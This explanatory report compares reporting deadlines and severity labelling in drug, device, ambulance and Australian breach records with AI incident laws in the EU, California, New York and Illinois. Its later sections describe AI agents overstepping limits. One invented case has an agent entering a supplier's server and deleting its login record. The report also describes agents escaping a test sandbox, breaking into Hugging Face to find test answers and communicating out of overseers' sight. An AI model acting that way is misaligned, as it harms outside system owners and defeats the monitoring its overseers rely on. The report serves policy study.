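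The rule was still in force in the summer of 2026, and the drug company Amgen filed under it on 31 July, two days after deciding that a data theft was material. Almost as many companies filed under Item 1.05 in the first seven and a half months of 2026 as in all of 2025, even though enforcement had weakened. This suggests that companies were not filing only out of fear of the SEC, although a rise in attacks could also explain the number of filings.

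## What do drug safety, ambulance and Australian breach records add?

Breach-reporting laws usually set the deadline, the reporting threshold and the penalty together, so it is hard to tell which of them affects the severity label. Other records separate them a little better. US makers of medical devices have the same deadline for reporting a death as for a malfunction, so labelling a death as a malfunction gives them no extra time. Ambulance services in England and Wales had the same response-time target but very different penalties, and the English services later got more time to judge each call. Australian organisations have up to 30 days to assess a suspected data breach, so their mistakes are less likely to come from haste.

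### Late reports of drug reactions

A drug company must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a patient's bad reaction within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information if the reaction is both serious and unexpected. According to Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015), serious reactions include deaths, hospital stays, disabilities and birth defects, and a reaction is unexpected if the drug's labelling doesn't list it. The company doesn't have to decide whether the drug caused the reaction, so it has less to judge than a company with an intruder in its network.

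*Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) measured how often companies met this deadline, using 1.6 million urgent reports that the FDA received between January 2004 and June 2014. According to Psychiatric News' *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported*, 9.9% of the reports were late, with 5.2% arriving after 16 to 90 days, 2.2% after 91 to 180 days and 2.5% after more than 180 days.

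According to Andrews (2015), in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*, drug companies were late with about 12% of the reports that involved a death, compared with about 9% of other reports. They took 16 to 90 days to submit 6.4% of the reports of deaths and 5.2% of the others, and more than 90 days to submit almost 6% of the reports of deaths and 4% of the others.

Part of the difference may be innocent. Karaca-Mandic told the Minnesota Daily that an investigation can take longer than 15 days, and a death may take longer to investigate than a rash. But the FDA wants companies to forward the raw information promptly, whatever they later find. Nearly half of the late reports took more than 90 days, so a deadline of 20 or 30 days would still have been too short for them. Marinovic thinks such widespread violations can only mean that the rules are unreasonable or that the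 FDA enforces them weakly.

The study can't show whether companies chose lower severity labels, because it covers only reactions they had already labelled serious and unexpected. A company can escape the 15-day deadline by calling a reaction less than serious or by misstating when it heard about the reaction, and Andrews notes that the FDA has sent companies letters complaining of both. The researchers therefore think their figures understate the problem.

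Downgrading could also explain some of the gap between deaths and other reactions. A company that wants to hold back a report of a hospital stay can argue that the reaction wasn't serious, and the case then drops out of the study. It can hardly argue that about a death, so it can only report the death late.

### Device reports that put deaths in other categories

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) is a similar study of medical devices, whose makers have 30 days to report. It covers 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. The counts below come from BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, and the percentages are calculated from them.

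| Type of event | Reports | Known to be late | Share known to be late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

So device makers were late least often with deaths, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. This comparison is uncertain because 15.5% of all reports had missing or invalid dates, and those reports may not be spread evenly across the three types. They also inflate the BMJ Group's headline figure of more than 1.2 million reports not submitted on time, of which about 600,000 were demonstrably late and the other 685,000 had no usable date.

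Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, although 3,028 manufacturers had the same deadline. This suggests most of the lateness came from problems at particular firms. The researchers recommended more active enforcement by the FDA, according to MedTech Dive.

An earlier study of the same database is more useful on severity labels. Whoever reports a device event files it as a death, an injury, a malfunction or "other". *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse* (2021) explains that the reporter must choose "death" if the device may have contributed to the death or if the cause is unknown. The researchers used software to search the text of the reports for patient deaths. About 17% of the events that ended in death had been filed in another category, according to a summary on PSNet, a US government website on patient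 safety.

The deadline probably doesn't explain this. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five authorities' rules, confirms that US device makers have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and reportable malfunctions alike. Filing a death as a malfunction therefore gains no time, but some reporters did it anyway. Some were right to, since a patient can die of an illness that plainly had nothing to do with the device. The reporters also weren't hiding the deaths, because they described them in the text. But some labels were probably too low, for reasons such as carelessness or a wish to keep the device's death count down.

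The EU's rules would allow a useful comparison, because a lower label can give a manufacturer five more days to report. Manufacturers must report an incident that led to a death, or to an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, within ten days, and most other serious incidents within 15. If well over 17% of deaths in Europe were filed in lower categories, that would be some evidence that deadlines affect labels.

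### The eight-minute ambulance target

From 2001, ambulance services in England had to reach 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. The control room assigned the category, so staff could affect the result by changing either the recorded response time or the category.

An ambulance service could meet a response-time target by lowering the category of some calls or raising that of others. Suppose the target is 75% and the service reaches 70 of its 100 category A calls in time. If it afterwards moves seven of the late calls to a lower category, it has reached 70 out of 93, or 75%. If it instead upgrades 20 minor calls from addresses near an ambulance station and reaches them all in time, it has reached 90 out of 120, also 75%.

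*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) examines ambulance response targets in England and Wales. From 2002 to 2005, the government published star ratings of England's ambulance trusts, the public bodies that run the services. A trust that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls in time got no stars, newspapers named it as failing, and its chief executive could lose their job. Wales had the same target but no star ratings, and the Welsh government lowered the target when the service missed it.

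| | England | Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Target for category A calls | 75% within 8 minutes | 75% within 8 minutes, later 65%, then 60% |
| Consequence of missing it | Public rating as a failure, chief executive's job at risk | A lower target |
| Result | Average of 75% from 2003 | Target missed, even after it was lowered |

In England, the number of ambulance trusts that met the eight-minute target rose from three in 2000–01 to 26 out of 31 in 2004–05. For less urgent calls, which had no such target, the share reached within eight minutes hardly changed. So the time limit seems to have had very little effect when missing it carried little penalty, but it changed behaviour a good deal when the penalty was severe.

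Some of the improvement was false. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the inspectorate for English health services, looked for trusts with suspiciously many responses just under eight minutes. Similar bunching in breach records could reveal biased labels. For each suspect trust, the Commission used the number of responses between seven and eight minutes to predict the number between eight and nine. In most of the cases where it judged the break significant, the actual number fell outside the range that chance would explain. Around a third of trusts had "corrected" their times. Much of the improvement was still real, because the Commission estimated that even the largest corrections had improved a trust's result by at most 6%, compared with gains of up to 20% since 1999.

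There is less evidence that staff changed the categories. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms chose a call's category according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, or changed it afterwards, but the Commission found hard evidence of this only once. In 2006, after whistle-blowers came forward, the Department of Health reported that six of the 31 trusts had recorded times inaccurately, and that trusts had sometimes changed a call's category after the job to fit the response time.

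False categories are harder to detect than false times, so this evidence can't show which were more common. False times produce a spike at eight minutes, but a false category looks like an honest judgement unless someone kept the original one. The share of emergency calls put in category A varied fivefold between trusts, which Bevan and Hamblin found more troubling than the corrected times. But each trust could define the category for itself, so the variation doesn't show which trusts were gaming the target, or in which direction.

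Exposure did not stop the practice everywhere. The inspectorate had found the Wiltshire service to be one of the worst offenders. In 2007, auditors reported that its control room staff had later changed the times of nearly 600 category A and nearly 90 category B calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The service had changed its leadership at least twice in the meantime.

### What happened when call handlers got more time

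By 2015, the most urgent ambulance calls were classed as Red 1 or Red 2. According to the National Audit Office's *NHS Ambulance Services* (2017), Red 2 covered serious but less immediately time-critical conditions such as strokes and heart attacks, and the target for both categories was to respond to 75% of calls within eight minutes. Call handlers traditionally had up to 60 seconds to assess a call, according to *What's next for England's ambulance services*. Services often sent several vehicles to one call so that the first to arrive would "stop the clock", then cancelled the others. Sending extra vehicles in this way resembles overreporting by a cautious company.

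From October 2015, several ambulance services gave call handlers longer to assess all calls except Red 1. NHS England tested various intervals and settled on a maximum of 240 seconds, which almost all of England was using in pilot form from October 2016 (NHS England, 2017). *Ambulance Response Programme* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017) compared the first pilot services with others that had kept the old rules, using data from October 2014 to March 2016.

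Of 30 indicators, 23 improved, five showed no significant change and two, both for less serious calls, got worse. The share of Red 2 calls reached within eight minutes rose by 6.6%. Fewer vehicles were cancelled after setting out, and Turner and colleagues estimated that the change could free 10,243 ambulances and other responders a week across England. They found no serious incidents that had been linked to the extra time.

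This trial comes close to the ideal test, in which only the deadline changes. But the pilot services had also introduced questions at the start of the call to pick out the most urgent cases, and these may explain part of the improvement. The researchers measured response times and vehicle use, not whether call handlers chose the right category more often. The closest evidence on category choice is that control rooms identified 72.8% of cardiac arrests as Red 1, up from 64.8% earlier in the pilot (NHS England, 2016). Red 1 calls got no extra assessment time, so that improvement came from the early questions.

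The trial therefore supports allowing more time for unclear cases, combined with a quick check so that obviously grave ones don't have to wait.

South East Coast Ambulance Service had already tried to gain time without permission when it had trouble meeting the Red 2 target in the winter of 2014–15, according to Elliott (2015), *A report and recommendations following a review of a project*. Some of its Red 2 calls came from NHS 111, the telephone line for less urgent problems, whose staff had decided that the patient needed an ambulance. Between 20 December and 24 February, the trust queued these calls, relabelled them "Red 3" and gave itself ten more minutes to reassess them before sending an ambulance.

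Unlike in most cases in the national audits, the trust openly invented a lower label because it couldn't meet the deadline for the proper one. It told neither its board nor the 111 call handlers. The local health authority that paid for the service became suspicious in February because a serious incident in the trust's records was labelled Red 3, which doesn't exist in the national system.

The trust also had to judge its own conduct by deciding which of the resulting incidents were serious, and it identified two. The health authority reviewed the trust's incident and complaint records and found 25 incidents linked to the project, seven of which appeared to be serious. Under the trust's procedure, the decision depended on an administrator without clinical training, so inexperience may explain the difference just as well as self-interest. HSJ reported that a later review found no definitive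 evidence that the policy had harmed patients, but that the review had to rely on poor data.

South East Coast Ambulance Service's *Response time targets* describes how English ambulance services adopted new categories in 2017, with average response times as targets. In an average, a response in 8 minutes and 1 second counts almost the same as one in 8 minutes, so staff gain little by taking a few seconds off a response time, but they can still gain by moving a very late call to a lower category.

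### Australia's 30 days and the Medlab breach

Australia's Privacy Act sets separate time limits for assessing a suspected breach and for reporting it. A breach is notifiable if a reasonable person would conclude that it is likely to cause serious harm to any of the people affected. An organisation with reasonable grounds to *suspect* a notifiable breach must carry out a "reasonable and expeditious assessment" and take all reasonable steps to finish it within 30 days. Once it has reasonable grounds to *believe* that one has occurred, it must notify the regulator, the Australian Information Commissioner, as soon as practicable.

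In October 2025 the Federal Court decided the first civil penalty case the Commissioner had brought under the Act. The judgment, Halley (2025), in *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)*, rests on facts both sides accepted, which makes it an unusually complete record of a first severity label that was wrong. Australian Clinical Labs, one of the country's largest private pathology companies, had bought the assets of a smaller company, Medlab, in December 2021. Two months later a criminal group attacked Medlab's computers.

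| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 February | The attackers lock files, demand a ransom and threaten to publish data within 48 hours. |
| 1 March | The company's security contractor stops checking for stolen data. |
| 2 March | The contractor reports its findings after 44.5 hours of work. |
| 21 March | By this date, the company has decided that the breach isn't notifiable. |
| 25 March | The government's cyber security centre warns the company that it may have to notify. The company replies that it doesn't believe any data left the network. |
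| 16 June | The centre tells the company that stolen Medlab data is on the dark web. The company's head of technical services accepts this the same afternoon. |
| 10 July | The company notifies the Commissioner. |
| 27 October | The company announces the breach publicly. |

The attackers had taken 86 gigabytes of data, including health records, on more than 223,000 people. The company first told the Commissioner about the theft 135 days after the attack.

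On the first night, the contractor told the company that the threat to publish was probably "merely a scare tactic" and suggested preparing a statement that no data had been lost. Its later investigation had little chance of changing that opinion. The contractor monitored only three of at least 127 affected computers and didn't look into the attackers' usual methods, which might have shown whether they tended to steal data. It also relied on a single firewall log, which it opened about four hours after the ransom demand first appeared. Medlab's firewalls kept only one hour of activity, so the record of what had left the network before the demand was probably gone.

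Justice Halley held that the company had enough information by 2 March to suspect a notifiable breach, despite the contractor's advice. The 30-day assessment period therefore ran until 1 April. The company reached its conclusion at least 11 days before that deadline. When the cyber security centre warned it, the company still had a week left, which it could have used to examine more of the computers. The judge found it unreasonable for the company to rely on an assessment it knew to be so limited.

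The company underclassified the breach through carelessness. The court saw no suggestion that anyone had acted deliberately, and the company gained nothing financially. It agreed to pay A$5.8 million: A$800,000 for the inadequate assessment, A$800,000 for notifying late and A$4.2 million for poor security. The maximum penalty was A$2.2 million for the inadequate assessment and the same for the late notification. The maximum is now A$50 million or more for each violation, according to the Commissioner's office, the OAIC.

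The company knew from 16 June that the breach was serious, so uncertainty did not cause the late notification. The court found that the company could have notified within two or three days, but it took 24. The law requires notification "as soon as practicable" at this stage and does not set a fixed number of days.

A 72-hour deadline might not have led to a better investigation, since the contractor had already reached its conclusion on the first night. But the GDPR also has a different rule for uncertain cases. Under the Australian rule, a company that looks briefly and finds no sign of theft has no grounds to believe that a notifiable breach occurred, so it reports nothing. The GDPR would have required this company to show that a risk to the patients was unlikely, and checking three of 127 computers wasn't enough to show that.

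### How far this applies to a firm judging its own incident

The records differ in what an organisation gains from a low label and in who can find out that the label was wrong.

| Record | What a lower label gains | Who can notice the error |
|---|---|---|
| US drug reports | The 15-day deadline no longer applies | The patient or doctor who reported the reaction, or the FDA |
| US device reports | No extra time | Anyone who reads the description of the event |
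| English ambulance calls | A late response no longer counts against the target | The crew that treats the patient |
| Australian data breaches | No report is due | Often nobody outside the firm, unless the stolen data appears |

The ambulance record is the best evidence that people under a time target will falsify records, and sometimes categories, if their jobs depend on the result. But ambulance staff could change a category after they knew the response had been late. A firm that wants to avoid a report usually has to choose a low severity label before the deadline, when it doesn't yet know whether the facts will contradict it. An ambulance trust could also spread its false entries over thousands of calls that each mattered little, whereas a firm with one large breach has to take the whole risk on one label. That should make the firm more careful, although it also has more to lose from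 reporting.

The drug record is less relevant to severity labels, but it shows that companies can miss deadlines that look easy to meet. Drug companies were late with one report in ten, even though they handle these reports every day, have five times as long as the GDPR allows and don't have to establish the cause. Somebody outside the company, such as a patient or doctor, usually knows about the reaction too and may ask what became of the report. A firm that finds signs of an incident only in its own logs has less reason to fear such questions.

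The Australian case is the most similar to the breaches and failures that other firms have to judge, but it is a single case, and it came to light because the criminals published the data. Like the European fines for late notification, it leaves out the companies that nobody caught, and also those that used the 30 days well, so it can't show how often a longer period improves the first label. It does suggest that a longer period won't help if nobody uses it to investigate. The English call handlers used their extra three minutes to ask the caller more questions, while the company's contractor stopped looking for stolen data on the fifth day and nobody took over the search.

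## Which AI incidents must be reported, how fast, and who judges their severity?

Australian Clinical Labs mainly had to establish whether the attackers had taken patients' data. After an AI failure, a developer may have to work out whether anyone was harmed, whether its system caused the harm and, under some laws, how much more dangerous the failure shows the system to be. The AI laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois set deadlines of between 24 hours and 15 days, but most of these start only once the developer has some answer to those questions.

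### High-risk systems in the EU: two, ten or 15 days

The EU AI Act has its most detailed reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or medical devices. Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
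- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition covers only outcomes that have already occurred. It excludes near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, whereas NIS2 also covers incidents "capable of causing" damage. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which industry has widely criticised.

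The provider, usually the firm that developed the system, must report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* reproduces the time limits.

| Event | When the provider must report | Latest date, counted from awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law protecting individuals | Immediately | 2 days |
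| Death | As soon as it establishes or suspects that the system caused the death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | As soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days |

Like DORA, Article 73 requires a report once the organisation has made a determination about the incident, and sets a final deadline counted from when it became aware of it. Suppose that on 1 March a provider receives a complaint that its hiring tool rejects older applicants. It must report at once if it finds on 6 March that the tool probably did discriminate unlawfully, and should report on 16 March even if it is still investigating.

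The provider might, however, be able to avoid the outer limit. The 15 days run from awareness of a *serious incident*, and an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm. The provider could argue that on 1 March it was aware only of a complaint, and that the 15 days don't begin until it has linked the complaint to the tool. An authority would have good reason to reject this, because the provider must report immediately once it has made that link, so the outer limit would serve almost no purpose. The wording still allows the argument, but it is weaker after a death, when suspicion alone is enough to require a report.

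The time limits can also start before the provider knows about the incident. They run from when the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of it. If the deployer is slow to tell the provider, the deadline doesn't move, so the provider may have very little time left to report. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a controller normally becomes aware of a breach only when its processor tells it, and its time limit starts then.

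If a provider cannot complete its report in time, it may send an incomplete one first. It must then send a complete report, but Article 73 sets no deadline for this. The provider must also investigate without delay and assess the risk. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction gives an authority some chance of checking an initial judgement that the system was not to blame.

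### Whether Article 73 already applies

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed most of them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

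White & Case adds that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the remaining provisions that had not been postponed took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so on paper it has applied since that date.

In practice, Article 73 may not bind anyone yet. It applies to providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which is in Chapter III, determines which systems are high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new dates as applying to systems classified under Article 6. If that classification does not take effect until December 2027, there are no high-risk systems to report on before then. But the Act could also mean that a hiring tool is already high-risk and only the design and testing duties are postponed. A provider that has a serious incident in the meantime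 would be safer reporting it.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Later that November, it still listed the guidance as in preparation. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the draft's definitions and examples remain provisional.

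### General-purpose models: deadlines from a voluntary code

The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance doesn't cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk" have a separate duty under Article 55. They must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. The postponement doesn't affect this duty, which is in Chapter V.

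Article 55 gives no number of days. The numbers come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary but which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises its limits for the first report:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
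- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

For incidents involving infrastructure or deaths, a reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough to require a report. The five-day category, which includes stolen model weights, has no counterpart in Article 3(49), so a developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that such a theft is not a serious incident until somebody uses the weights to cause harm.

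The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence, the developer's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The developer notes any of this information that it lacks. It can report the root cause and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses, later. The developer then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep its documentation for at least five years, which should help later reviewers establish what its staff knew when they chose the first severity label.

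The Commission published its template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal would have expected the template to have a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Such a field would make it easier to compare first reports with final ones and see how often the first understated severity.

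### California: most categories require an injury

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The state encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models trained with less, however capable those models are.

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

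- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which a model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes unsupervised or evades control
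- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and may amend the report later. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

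The 24-hour rule covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and announce that they will use them to attack a hospital's computers that night. People may be about to die, but the theft isn't a critical safety incident because nobody has been hurt yet, so the 24 hours don't start. Only incidents in the deception category can require a report before anyone is harmed.

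The bill was broader two months before it passed. The table compares the final version with the one analysed in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for a hearing on 16 July.

| Category | July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any unauthorised access, modification or theft | Only if death or bodily injury results |
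| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury or damage to rights in money or property | Only death or bodily injury |
| Deception | Any deception to subvert the developer's controls outside an evaluation | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion |

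The change in the last row lowered the number of casualties needed, but the other three narrowed the duty. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. One limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", and another reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

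There was a case for narrowing the bill, because the July wording would have covered an employee who opened a file of weights without permission, and the state could have received many such reports. But that wording depended on whether someone had accessed the weights, which a developer can usually determine from its own records. Under the final law, the developer has to connect the theft to an injury, which strangers may cause months later in another country. It will often lack the facts to do that, and it has little reason to look for them.

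The lower penalty weakens the incentive to report doubtful cases. In the cost model, if a report costs $200,000 and an omission has a 25% chance of being discovered, a $10 million penalty makes reporting worthwhile when the incident has more than an 8% chance of being reportable. With a $1 million penalty, that threshold rises to 80%. A real developer would also fear lawsuits and bad publicity, which would lower both thresholds. The penalty applies only to large developers (annual revenue above $500 million), although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

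### New York and Illinois: 72 hours from a reasonable belief

New York's RAISE Act also began with a broader definition. In the original text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, a "safety incident" could be a theft of model weights, a critical failure of controls or a model acting on its own without a user's request. The event had to give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be injured. Willkie (2025) put the maximum penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

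Lawmakers then replaced the whole article. The new version in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts California's four categories almost word for word and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York kept a much shorter deadline than California. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred or within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. If its engineers learn those facts at 09:00 on Monday and a committee makes the determination at 09:00 on Friday, the first 72-hour period to end is the one that began with the facts, on Thursday morning, before the committee has met. The period that begins with the determination ends the following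 Monday. The section doesn't specify which deadline applies. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a duty to report whenever the developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, which supports the Thursday deadline.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) avoids this ambiguity. It uses the same four categories but starts the 72 hours only when the developer learns sufficient facts. A developer that has those facts gains nothing by delaying its decision, but it can still avoid learning them, because the Act doesn't say how thoroughly the developer must investigate.

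Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The duty to report incidents should start when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The statute gives 2028 only for the developer's published safety framework and for audits, though the summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as saying that incident reporting starts that year.

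| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of reporting duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| What starts the deadline | Discovery of the incident | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
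| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

From January 2027, most large developers will in effect have 72 hours instead of 15 days to judge the same kinds of incident. The best test of how a deadline affects severity labels would change only the deadline. This change comes close, but it probably won't reveal much, because the trigger and the penalties change on the same day and incidents this serious should be rare. The reports are also exempt from the states' public records laws, and the agencies will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them.

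### Three invented cases

These cases assume that all the laws are fully in force, that each model is above the 10²⁶ threshold and counts as posing systemic risk in the EU, and that its developer has signed the Code of Practice.

A hospital in Lyon uses an AI tool to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. On Monday the tool gives a man with chest pain a low priority, and he dies of a heart attack after waiting three hours. The hospital suspects the tool that evening but doesn't tell its provider until Thursday. Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it too suspects that the tool caused the death. If the hospital's awareness counts, three days of the ten-day deadline have already passed.

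The provider mainly has to judge whether the tool caused the man's death. A nurse could have overruled the tool, and he might have died even with prompt treatment. Since the definition includes indirect causes, a wrong ranking that delayed his treatment is probably enough. But a provider that convinces itself he could not have been saved will conclude that there was no serious incident to report.

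If the tool is legally a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so the provider reports the death under the medical device rules, which also allow ten days. The developer of the general-purpose model inside the tool has ten days to report under the Code if it reasonably suspects that its model was the cause, though it may never hear of the case. If the man had died in Chicago, the developer would probably have had nothing to report under any of the three state laws, because a single death is far below the catastrophic threshold and a bad ranking is unlikely to count as a loss of control.

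In another case, an intruder copies the weights of a frontier model, and the developer finds out the next day. The Code gives it five days to report. The three state laws don't require a report, because nobody has been injured, although a developer whose shares are listed in New York would still have to decide whether the theft was material to investors. Eight months later, police abroad find a copy of the model on the laptop of a man who injured several people in an attack. The developer has to decide whether the injuries resulted from the theft. It could reasonably argue that they didn't, because he would have got the same help from a model that anyone can download.

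Finally, suppose a company asks an AI agent to collect suppliers' prices. The agent finds a password in public code, logs in to a supplier's server, reads a few files and leaves without damaging anything. Models did similar things during security tests in 2026. Article 73 probably doesn't apply, because a price-comparison tool is unlikely to be high-risk. The Code's five-day limit applies if this was a *serious* cybersecurity breach, which the developer must judge for itself. If the files contained personal data, the developer must also consider whether the agent infringed fundamental rights.

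In the three states, whether the developer must report the incident depends on whether the agent deceived it. Suppose the agent deleted the record of its login. It may have been hiding the intrusion from the monitoring system, or clearing temporary files as it did after every task. If it was hiding the intrusion, the developer must still decide whether this demonstrates a materially increased risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Two careful engineers could read the same log and disagree about both the agent's purpose and the risk.

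| Case | Article 73 | Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage error, one death | 10 days, unless the tool is a medical device | 10 days, if the developer reasonably suspects its model | Probably no report |
| Stolen weights, no injury so far | No report | 5 days | No report |
| Agent enters an outside system, no lasting damage | Probably no report | 5 days, if the breach is serious | Only if the agent's deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

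### Who can challenge the developer's judgement

When a patient dies, relatives can complain, and the hospital has its own records. Outsiders can see far less of a theft of model weights or an agent's deleted log, which limits what the public can report. California accepts reports from the public through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the New York and Illinois laws also provide for them.

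California and Illinois forbid developers from retaliating against employees who report violations or serious dangers, if those employees are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. California's whistleblower protections use a broader definition of a critical safety incident than its reporting duty does. The broader definition includes incidents involving models below the 10²⁶ threshold and thefts of model weights that lead only to property damage.

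Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The audit covers the Act's section on safety frameworks, not the section on reporting incidents. A framework has to describe how the developer identifies critical safety incidents, so the auditor can check whether staff followed that procedure. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to review incidents the developer decided not to report. Unlike the GDPR, it doesn't require the developer to keep a record of them either.

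## How were the AI agent incidents of 2026 classified and disclosed?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their AI agents had entered or altered outside systems without permission, mostly during tests. Legal requirements prompted very little of this disclosure. The dates come from victims, journalists, members of Congress, outside researchers and the companies' own statements. The detail most often missing is the severity label that staff chose when they first noticed a problem.

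### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and had confined them to an isolated environment. The agents escaped and went looking for the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

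*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the dates of the two companies' announcements, and *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives the date of OpenAI's discovery. The earlier dates come from a letter to OpenAI by the Democratic congressman Greg Casar (2026), who wants stricter regulation of AI companies but took the dates from reports by OpenAI and outside investigators.

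| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first get past the boundary between OpenAI's systems and the internet. |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security systems flag suspicious activity. Testing continues. |
| 5 July | They flag suspicious activity again. Testing continues. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has breached its systems. |
| 19 July | OpenAI discovers the attack. |
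| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |
| 10 August | A California official testifies that the intrusion was not reportable. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish fuller reports. |

OpenAI announced its part two days after discovering it, which would have met even the 72-hour deadlines that start in New York and Illinois in 2027. But the announcement came 24 days after the first alert.

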